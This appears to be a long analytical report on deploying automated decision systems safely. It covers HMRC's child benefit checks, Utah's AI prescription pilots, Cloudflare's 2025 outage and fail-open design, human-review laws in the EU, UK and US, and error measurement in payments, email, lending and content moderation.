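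The reported share of the pilot's enquiries that found a breach of the rules also fell over time. In November 2025, HMRC was still telling MPs that it was nearly three-quarters, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants later overturned about 14% of the pilot's ineligible verdicts on appeal. Reversals on that scale would reduce a share of 71% to the 61% in the audit report, so they may account for most of the fall from nearly three-quarters.

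### What a pilot can support

A pilot provides evidence only for the process it tested, including the data, checks, staff, letters and pace. Before expanding, a team can list these for the full-scale process and mark every difference from the pilot. A small difference, such as a new letterhead, needs no new evidence. If a difference could change which people get blocked, or how easily those people can prove a mistake, the team should run another pilot that includes the change.

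The team can sometimes estimate the effect of a change from records it already has. HMRC knew the employment check had removed 527 of 4,183 matches in the pilot. At the same rate, dropping the check would have caused about 3,000 unnecessary suspensions among 23,794. The actual number was 5,327, but even the lower estimate was a good reason to wait for trained staff.

A pilot can also contain evidence that nobody examines. Dunton reported that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal the problem there. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants (90%) turned out to be eligible. If the pilot's cases were similar, about 126 of the 140 would have been eligible, compared with 65 at the average rate for all the pilot's matches. A difference that large would be obvious in 140 cases if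 someone counted them separately.

HMRC now plans to extend the look-back period again, because it expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast. Marks says the new version will exclude absences that ended before the claim began and will avoid investigating people twice for the same absence. These safeguards are sensible, but neither the pilot nor the restart has tested them with a longer look-back, so they need their own trial.

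### Expanding in stages

HMRC's first rollout began slowly, with 200 to 400 enquiries a week, then sped up sharply in mid-September. HMRC didn't start deciding the cases until October, so it expanded the rollout before it had any outcomes from the new process.

The restart in March 2026 was more cautious. Claimants had a month to send evidence before HMRC suspended anything. If HMRC then suspended their payments, they had another month before a final decision. HMRC opened at most 50 new enquiries a week until the second half of April, and then about 100. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters.

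By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, more than a cap of 100 a week would have allowed, and had closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible and compares this with 39% in the first rollout. But the new process removes employed people before opening an enquiry, so the fairer comparison is with the 49% in the last row of the earlier table. On that measure, the closed cases show no clear improvement in targeting, though five-sixths of the new cases had no outcome yet. The month's notice is an improvement whatever the final figure, because families can now correct a mistake before they lose money.

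A health regulator's plan sets out the stages in advance. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can issue new prescriptions for a short list of topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the trial to 12 months.

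In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. Later reviews only find mistakes after the AI has issued the prescription, which is more acceptable for an acne cream than for a drug that could cause lasting harm. The samples are also small. By the rule of three described earlier, even 100 error-free prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of about 3%. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

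A stage needs more cases when those cases are more varied. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system covers nearly 200 medications, so the first stage averages little more than one patient per medication. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce responds to a letter about this pilot signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

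A stage should end only when the results are good enough. If it ends after a fixed number of cases regardless of the results, a system that makes many mistakes will advance as quickly as one that makes none. The team should set the acceptable number of errors before the stage begins, and wait until most of the outcomes are known before deciding whether to end it.

### What to watch before labels arrive

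Once a system is live, some failures show up long before anyone knows which decisions were wrong. A team can watch for these every day:

| Daily measure | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|
| Shares of cases blocked, allowed and sent to review | A faulty input, a new model or an attack |
| Distribution of scores | A change in the cases or the model, even if the block rate is steady |
| Missing, repeated or out-of-date inputs | A supplier has changed or stopped a data feed |
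| Complaints and appeals per 100 blocks | More false blocks, or a clearer notice |
| Reversals in each subgroup | A rule that fails for one kind of person |

The score distribution can reveal changes that don't affect the block rate. Suppose a system blocks 1.2% of payments and normally sends 4% to review. If a model change doubles the number of mid-range scores, the review queue may double while the block rate stays at 1.2%. HMRC's match rate barely moved when the look-back period grew from one year to five, so a stable rate doesn't show that the inputs are unchanged. The team should therefore record each input's definition and check whether it has changed.

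To set an alarm, the team needs to know how much a measure normally varies. A common choice is to investigate any day more than three standard deviations from the average. The payment system from the first section blocks an average of 120 of 10,000 payments a day. If the daily number of blocks has a standard deviation of 15, the team would investigate any day with fewer than 75 or more than 165 blocks. A low number deserves attention too, because the system may have stopped detecting fraud.

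If a measure's daily numbers follow a bell curve, this alarm goes off by chance about once a year. But a team that watches 50 measures should expect a false alarm about once a week, and may start to ignore them. The team can reserve the strictest response for a few important measures and have someone look at the others before acting.

The overall alarm can still miss a serious problem. If false blocks double from 40 to 80 a day, total blocks rise to 160, which is within the limits. Suppose all 40 extra blocks affect customers with foreign cards, who normally have about 15 blocks among 500 payments a day. If only chance causes their daily variation, the upper limit for this group is about 26, so 55 blocks would set off the group's own alarm on the first day.

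Detecting slow changes requires averaging over a longer period. A rise from 120 to 130 blocks a day is too small for the daily alarm to detect, but the average of 28 independent days varies much less than the daily count, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The upper limit for that average is about 128.5, so the increase should show up within a month or so.

### An alarm for HMRC's phone calls

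HMRC had no direct measures of claimants' experience, but it did count their calls. It expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the total alone told it little. Dividing by the number of active enquiries gives a more useful measure, which the National Audit Office calculated for each week. Some of the weeks were:

| Week starting | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
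|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 12.9 |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16.0 |

In the five weeks from 11 August, before the expansion, the average was 7.7 calls per 100 active enquiries, with a standard deviation of 2.0. An alarm set at two standard deviations above the average (11.7) would have gone off at the end of the week that began on 29 September. HMRC had opened about 9,600 enquiries by then. If it had stopped at that point, about 14,200 claimants would have avoided an immediate suspension, and more than half of them were probably eligible. An alarm set at three standard deviations (13.7) would have gone off only after HMRC had stopped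 opening enquiries.

A limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and five weeks is a short baseline. The baseline is also flawed because HMRC had already dropped the employment check when those weeks began. An alarm that compares a rollout with its own first weeks can detect a deterioration but not a fault present from the start. Call rates from the pilot would have been a better baseline.

More calls don't prove that suspensions are wrong, because ineligible people call too. An alarm should therefore lead to a quick check of actual cases. One trained person at HMRC could have checked the employment records for 50 randomly chosen suspended claims within days, and would have found about 11 people who were still working in the UK.

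Complaints and compensation were also poor measures of harm. HMRC noted that complaints had not risen, but it counted them across all its child benefit checks, so a rise in complaints about one check could go unnoticed. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The low total is poor evidence that the harm was small, because claimants had to come forward and show loss or distress.

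### What to watch once labels arrive

Once outcomes come in, the team can measure false allows and false blocks directly, using the audits and randomly released cases described in earlier sections. It should repeat the calibration check near each threshold and calculate error rates for each subgroup. It should also measure how long the system's mistakes last. HMRC, for example, could not calculate how long eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

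Recent months look better than they are because some disputes haven't come in yet. The team should therefore give each month the same amount of time, for instance by comparing the fraud reported within 30 days of payment for January and April payments. HMRC's early outcomes, by contrast, looked worse than they were because the eligible cases closed first.

### The Cloudflare outage

Some failures happen too quickly for a weekly alarm to catch. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, scores each visit by how likely it is to come from a bot. Site owners can use the score to block bots automatically. On 18 November 2025, a fault in this system made many sites unreachable.

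Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a file that lists the traits, or features, its bot-detection model uses. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes so that the model can keep up with new bots. At 11:05, engineers changed the database permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software allowed up to 200. Cloudflare sent its whole network a new file that contained more than 200.

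The two versions of the company's traffic software failed differently. The newer one crashed and returned an error page for any traffic that depended on the bot module, so real visitors could not get through. It failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behavior for this situation. The older version kept running but gave every visit a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots would have blocked many real people.

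When the older version failed, it gave every visit the same score, so a site's rule would not have treated the score as missing. A team that plans only for a system that stops could easily overlook this failure. A check on the score distribution would have caught it at once, because normal traffic never produces the same score for every visit.

An automated test detected the errors at 11:31, three minutes after they first appeared in customers' traffic. The fix took about three more hours. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. It did so because only some parts of the database produced the faulty file. The company's status page also went down, by coincidence. At 14:24 the team stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 it had replaced the faulty one with an earlier version, which restored most traffic.

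Better alarms would have saved only minutes, but a record of every recent change, including changes to systems that only supply data, might have saved hours, because the database change came 23 minutes before the first errors.

### Choosing how a system fails

Cloudflare has since changed how its products handle failures. Cloudflare (2026) says it prefers to "fail stale", which means rejecting a faulty update and continuing to use the last version that worked. If no such version is available, each product fails open or closed, depending on which does less harm. Bot detection now fails open because the company considers a few unwanted bots much better than an unreachable site.

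Other systems call for different choices:

| System | If the latest update is faulty | If no score is available |
|---|---|---|
| Bot detection on a shop's website | Use the previous version | Allow visits |
| Card payments | Use the previous version for a few hours | Allow small payments and hold large ones |
| Benefit payments | Use the previous version | Keep paying, and check later |
| An AI agent's commands | Use the previous version | Block anything the user can't undo |
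| Logins to private systems | Use the previous version | Refuse, with an emergency route for staff |

Fail-open is dangerous if an outsider can cause the failure. A thief who can crash a fraud check by sending malformed payments can then send fraudulent ones unchecked. Limiting the number and value of unchecked payments reduces the damage, as does ending fail-open mode after a fixed time unless a person renews it. Failing stale becomes less safe as the old version ages, particularly when adversaries are changing their methods.

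During the November outage, Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed as intended. It refused most new logins, and none of the failed attempts reached the systems behind it. This inconvenienced staff at the affected companies, but letting everyone in would have been worse.

A team should test each failure mode by deliberately causing it, for example by feeding the system an empty file, an oversized file, and a file that gives every case the same score. The last test matters because a system can pass the other two and still act on meaningless scores.

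### Releasing changes gradually

Before the November fault, Cloudflare already released new software in steps, starting with its own employees and then free customers, but it sent configuration changes, such as the feature file, to the whole network within seconds. It now releases most configuration changes gradually too, and the software automatically returns to the previous version if errors rise. The company expects that a repeat of the fault would affect only a small share of traffic before the system detected it.

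A second outage, on 5 December 2025, shows why Cloudflare had valued speed. Engineers were rushing to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in a popular web framework, and their change broke 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Waiting a day would have left customers exposed. But Cloudflare's test had detected the November errors within three minutes, so even a ten-minute trial on a small share of traffic can catch a major fault.

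Subtler faults take longer to detect. Suppose the payment company gives a random 5% of its 10,000 daily payments to a new model and the rest to the old one. If the new model blocks everything, the team will know within minutes. If it only doubles the block rate, the trial group will have about 12 blocks a day instead of 6, which could be chance. After three days, the group would have about 36 blocks instead of 18, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. The random split helps because a holiday or a wave of fraud affects both models.

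### Who may stop the system

HMRC realised around mid-October that it needed to act. Yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped only at the end of the month. An internal audit found that no single senior person was responsible for the checks, and that no group was responsible for approving the move from pilot to full operation.

At least one person on duty should be able to stop automatic decisions without asking anyone, because an unnecessary stop usually costs less than a delayed one. With the earlier figures of 100 for a false allow and 20 for a false block, switching off blocking at the payment company costs about 300 an hour, because the system normally stops 80 frauds a day. If a fault makes the system block every payment, each hour spent looking for a manager adds about 8,000. Switching off blocking would cost more if thieves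 noticed, so the person should also tell the system's owner immediately.

Restarting automatic decisions should be harder than stopping them. The owner should approve a restart only after seeing the cause of the fault, evidence that the fix works, and a plan to begin with a small number of cases. The team also needs separate switches for automatic allowing and automatic blocking. For example, a welfare agency that finds it is suspending the wrong payments should be able to turn off automatic suspensions while automatic payments continue.

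Software can shut down the screening automatically when the failure is unmistakable, for instance when every score is identical. If less obvious signs also triggered an automatic stop, attackers could produce those signs on purpose to disable the screening.

The switch must also work during the failure. In November, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was down. The company's own security tools also blocked some engineers from the systems they needed to repair. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using it.

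### Undoing the damage

Rolling back the software prevents new mistakes but doesn't correct earlier ones. Cloudflare's traffic recovered soon after the company restored the old file, but HMRC had to correct thousands of individual cases. HMRC restored the employment check at the end of October and used it to resume 5,327 payments by mid-November. Of the claims it eventually confirmed as eligible, it had settled 76% by then and 93% by the end of December. Some families waited months for a decision.

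To repair mistakes quickly, a team must be able to find every case that a faulty version decided. The record of each decision should include the time, the inputs, the score, the versions of the model and rules, and the letter or message the person received. HMRC couldn't say how many claimants had received its 73-question form, because it held the data in a format that was hard to search. With a complete record, a team can rerun the affected cases through the corrected process, restore payments to everyone who now passes, and contact the others.

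## Where the law requires a person

A system can pass every test of accuracy and still need a person, because some laws limit what software may decide about people. The limits mostly depend on what the decision does to someone, and they differ on when the person has to act. In December 2026, the main rules are:

| Rule | What it covers | May software refuse alone? | When a person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
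| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Only under three exceptions | Before the decision, or usually on request under an exception |
| UK data protection law | The same kinds of decision | Usually | Afterwards, on request |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms' decisions on posts and accounts | Yes | When the user complains |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk systems, such as credit scoring | The Act leaves this to other laws | While the system is in use |
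| Medicare pilot and some US state laws | Health coverage | No | Before a denial |

Most spam filters and most checks on an AI agent's commands probably fall outside these rules, because they decide nothing significant about a person.

### The EU's default rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the official commentary is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

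Software may decide alone under three exceptions: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The commentary mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something a law may authorise, so an anti-fraud purpose isn't an exception by itself.

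*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the rule as a prohibition in principle, although its wording sounds like a right that somebody has to claim. The rule therefore applies to an organisation even if none of its customers invokes it.

### When a score is the decision

The CJEU reached that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers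 made the decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in that argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU agreed that this would let companies get around Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

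A company that sells scores therefore can't assume that its customers carry the whole legal duty. A buyer should count how often its staff decide against the score. If they refuse 990 of every 1,000 applicants below the cut-off, their signatures may make little legal difference. A high rate of agreement is a reason to check whether staff considered anything besides the score, though it isn't conclusive by itself.

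The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new version would no longer be framed as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the rewrite would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The simplification law the EU adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22.

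### The UK's right of challenge

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced its Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), software may now make most significant decisions alone if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations*.

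Two restrictions remain on decisions made by software alone. A decision that uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal basis. Software also may not decide alone if the organisation's legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved purpose for which the organisation doesn't have to weigh the effect on people.

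A UK lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically and offer human review afterwards, while an EU lender must first qualify for one of the exceptions. The difference may be small if the EU lender can show that automation is necessary for the loan contract, because it then owes applicants much the same safeguards. In both cases, applicants get a review only if they request it, and many people who are wrongly blocked never ask for one.

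### What counts as human involvement

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that, for involvement to be meaningful, the person should review the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account.

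A person should review every decision, because spot checks leave the cases in between unreviewed. The random audits described earlier are still worth doing, but they don't turn an automatic decision into a human one. Neither does designing the system or typing in the data.

The ICO also distinguishes decisions from fixed rules. If a shop accepts only certain types of card, a person made that choice in advance and the software applies it. A system that evaluates someone's payment history and behaviour is making a decision. Whether that decision is significant depends on its effects. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be significant, but declining one shoe purchase probably isn't. If an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone.

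This guidance is a draft, and the ICO (2026) took comments on it until 29 May. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Ministers can separately make regulations that define meaningful involvement, so a process that qualifies today may need checking again.

Many employers misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO examined hiring tools that score job applicants. Most employers believed the tools only supported their managers' decisions. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every applicant but concentrated on those the tool marked green, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

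The same process can therefore give successful applicants a human decision but reject others automatically, so the manager saves time on the people whom a mistake would hurt. An employer that wrongly counts the click as human involvement may also fail to tell rejected applicants that they can contest the decision. Those applicants are then worse off than if the employer had admitted that the software decided.

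### Complaints and oversight in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, lets an online platform remove a post or suspend an account automatically. Under Article 20, the platform must give users at least six months to complain, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone but must have appropriately qualified staff supervise the decisions. Small companies are mostly exempt. Requiring human review only for complaints suits a service with millions of posts, since people need to look only at the disputed ones, but it gives no human check to a user who doesn't complain.

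Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. They needn't approve each decision, so the duty is closer to the stop switch in the previous section than to a review queue. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits or score people's credit, but the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

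The oversight duty hasn't started. It was due in August 2026 for systems on that list, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duty starts on 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore avoid the duty by not significantly changing the design of an old credit model. This is a bad incentive, because old models are the most likely to have drifted.

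### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

US health coverage has the clearest one-sided rules. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means that a doctor must get approval before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. Several states let software grant that approval but not refuse it:

- **California** (SB 1120, 2024): software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That judgement belongs to a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue.
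- **Texas** (SB 815, 2025): a company reviewing requests may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly".
- **Arizona** (HB 2175, 2025): the insurer's medical director must review each denial on grounds of medical necessity individually, using independent judgement, and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

The wording affects what the software may do before the clinician sees a case. In Arizona, it could apparently recommend a denial as long as the director really reconsiders it. The Texas wording is stricter, because a decision that follows the software's recommendation could count as made partly by machine. California's law also covers delay, which can harm a patient in pain as much as a refusal.

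Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing a similar rule in six states in January 2026. Its pilot, WISeR, covers a few services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as electrical nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Private technology companies review requests for these services. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the aim is to approve requests automatically "wherever possible", but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

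### The argument for a one-sided rule

Patients don't choose the software their insurer uses. If it wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money and can adjust or replace the system. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient bears most of the harm and can only appeal. The insurer also has a reason to undercount that harm, and the cost formula for thresholds can't correct for this. Requiring a clinician for denials makes the insurer spend something on each refusal.

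The argument for a rule that always favours approval is weaker when a wrong approval also hurts someone who had no say. CMS points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. In card fraud, an automatic approval may take money from a cardholder who never dealt with the shop. Always favouring approval would be a poor fit for card fraud checks, and for an AI agent's commands it would usually protect the wrong party.

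### Whether the clinician protects the patient

A clinician who signs whatever the software proposes delays decisions without protecting patients. Suppose the software proposes 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong. Clinicians who spend six minutes on each and catch half the mistakes use 1,000 hours and protect 500 patients. Clinicians who spend 30 seconds on each and catch 2% of the mistakes use 83 hours but protect only 20 patients, and all 10,000 still wait for a signature. The poor results of the Claude Code testers and most bail judges suggest that the second case is plausible.

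WISeR's payment scheme is also a concern because the companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews. CMS lowers their pay for inaccurate decisions, and they earn nothing from a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. But if a company earned $200 from each denial that stood, and only one in ten wrongly denied patients appealed and won, a wrongful denial would still earn it $180 on average, before any penalty. CMS's audits are a better safeguard than the appeal rule because they don't depend on patients appealing.

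The pilot has started badly. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients called it "horrendous" and full of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says that about 1,000 pages of records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm.

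Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. One company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. CMS told another that its "denial patterns" raised questions. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

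These problems show that requiring a clinician for each denial does little to protect a patient whose request is stuck before anyone decides it. Approving low-risk requests automatically when the company misses its deadline would help such patients more. The letters don't establish that the clinician rule caused the delays or that patients lost care they needed. Two of the companies blamed a rushed start, and one of those said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

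CMS could also test the clinicians by planting wrong denials, like the known cases suggested earlier for fraud reviewers. If the clinicians reverse almost none of them, the companies are meeting the requirement only on paper.

### What people say they accept

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues asked 777 people in the US about automated decisions (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, September 2026). They randomly assigned each participant to one of four situations: setting a health insurance premium, hiring, sentencing someone to prison or setting a mortgage rate. Participants separately rated how acceptable it was for a person and for an automated system to make the judgement, then explained why. The table shows the share who gave a positive rating.

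| Situation | Person decides | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Participants significantly preferred a person in every situation except insurance. About half accepted each option for insurance, possibly because many participants objected to pricing people by their health risk at all, whoever sets the price.

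Those who preferred a human decision-maker said a person could notice what the data leave out. One said that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may lack a long credit history without being bad risks. Others worried about human prejudice and moods, and thought software would be faster and more consistent. Some thought software suited clear-cut checks, such as whether an applicant has the required education. This is close to the condition that a decision should be structured.

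When Bosri and colleagues made participants choose between accuracy and equal treatment of groups, 68% to 80% chose the options that favoured accuracy. However, the example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes, and people might be less tolerant of a system that favoured one race.

The situations were hypothetical, and all the participants lived in the US. The insurance question was about the price of a policy, so the answers are weak evidence of how people view refusals of treatment. Participants rated either a person or a system, but not a system that approves alone and leaves refusals to a person, so the study can't show whether the public would accept the rule that Medicare is testing.

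## Five domains judged by the four conditions

Card payments, email, loan applications, social media and checks for money laundering all produce large numbers of similar cases, and most have written rules. They differ mainly in whether anyone finds out that a decision was wrong, and in how badly the mistake harms the person affected.

### Card payments

Card payments come closest to meeting all four conditions. The possible answers are fixed, the volume is huge, and many fraud reports arrive within weeks, though cardholders may have 120 days to dispute a charge. Most errors are small and reversible. A buyer whose card is wrongly declined can try another, and a cardholder who disputes a fraudulent charge normally gets the money back.

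According to Stripe's guides, about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and the false-block rate is below 0.05%. If Radar catches 80% of fraud, up to 38% of the payments it blocks could be honest. With the earlier costs of 100 for a false allow and 20 for a false block, blocking would still prevent losses of 80,000 per million payments, at a cost of up to 10,000.

The rate of wrongly declined payments is the least certain of these figures. Stripe could measure it by letting a few randomly chosen blocked payments through, but that figure would leave out payments that the customer's bank refuses using its own model. A shop can get a rough lower limit by counting customers who are declined, complete the same order with another card and never dispute the charge, though this misses everyone who gave up and went elsewhere.

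Mistakes on bank wires are much harder to reverse than mistakes on card payments. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) notes that transfers on Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, are final once they settle. Any test of a fraud model therefore has to include the time investigators have before the money leaves. PYMNTS also reports that a JPMorganChase model found more fraudulent wires with the same number of alerts, but did not increase the dollar value flagged. A bank that counted only cases would consider this a clear improvement, although the extra frauds may have been small. A team with permission to automate decisions on card payments should seek separate permission for wires.

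### Email and malware

An email filter usually keeps the messages it blocks in a spam folder, so the recipient can move a wrongly blocked message back to the inbox. Keeping the messages also makes false blocks measurable, whereas a declined payment leaves no sign of whether it was legitimate. The team can ask volunteers to judge a random sample of their own filtered messages without releasing any spam.

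Users also label messages all day by clicking "report spam" or "not spam". They notice spam in their inbox, but few search the spam folder unless they are expecting something, so these clicks, like appeals, undercount false blocks. Google says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This figure measures recall, and a filter could reach it while also diverting many legitimate messages.

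Spammers get quick feedback too. They can open their own accounts, send themselves test messages to see what gets through, and click "not spam" to mislead the filter. A team that retrains on users' clicks should give little weight to new accounts and to sudden bursts of identical verdicts.

A security team can check decisions about malware more reliably than decisions about spam, because it can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what the file does. The team can also rescan stored files months later, when researchers know more about an attack, so it can label blocked files as well as allowed ones. But some malicious programs stay inactive when they detect a test machine, so a clean result doesn't prove that a file is safe.

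The possible harm also differs. A spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds, but a malicious attachment can lock a hospital out of its records. An organisation can reasonably quarantine an attachment that has a 5% chance of being malicious while delivering messages that are equally likely to be spam.

Quarantine protects people only if they can get the item back in time. Many email providers delete spam after about 30 days, and a job offer may expire sooner. A message that the server refuses outright never reaches a folder, so a filter should refuse messages only when it is nearly certain. Quarantine can also cause damage. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows XP file for a virus, and many computers that quarantined the file kept restarting, which made the file hard to restore. Antivirus software should therefore need a person's approval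 before it removes a file that the computer needs to start.

### Loan applications

Consumer loan decisions are well structured. Lenders know which facts matter, such as income, existing debts and past repayments, and they receive many similar applications. But outcomes take months or years to appear, and lenders see them only for people who got a loan. A lender that approves 60,000 of 100,000 applications can eventually count its defaults, but it can't count its false blocks, the rejected applicants who would have repaid. There could be anywhere from zero to 40,000 of them.

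Even if every outcome were known, people would still disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose the lender earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of default is 500/5,500, or about 9%. If 100 applicants each have a 15% chance of defaulting, lending to them all would lose $32,500 on average. Refusing them makes sense for the lender, even though about 85 would have repaid. Each of those 85 has reason to call the refusal a mistake. Better predictions could separate some of them from the applicants who would default, but a different threshold could not.

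A lender can sometimes see how rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. This helps, but those applicants are a selected group because another lender approved them, and they may have borrowed less or at a different interest rate. The lender could also approve a small random share of the people just below its cut-off, as Stripe did with blocked payments. It would have to keep these loans small, because a borrower who can't repay is left with a debt and a damaged credit record, whereas a released card payment mostly risks the shop's money.

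The delay also makes old evidence hard to use. Under Deng's method, if labels are a year old on average, allowing for change of just 0.27% of the error limit per day uses up the whole limit. A recession can change default rates much faster than that. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier warning, but they are a stand-in for default and may miss borrowers who start missing payments later.

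Kahneman and Klein recommended algorithms for personal loans because people judge them poorly. That is still a good reason to have a model score applicants, but the lender can't tell how rejected applicants would have done, whether a model or a loan officer rejected them. Automatic approval of small loans is easier to justify than automatic refusal, because the lender can check how approved loans turn out and bears most of the losses itself.

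### Removing posts

Meta publishes unusually direct figures on its false blocks on Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, meaning that 8% to 9% of removals were mistakes.

The company first released such figures for the third quarter of 2025, when precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, puts wrongful removals that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across both.

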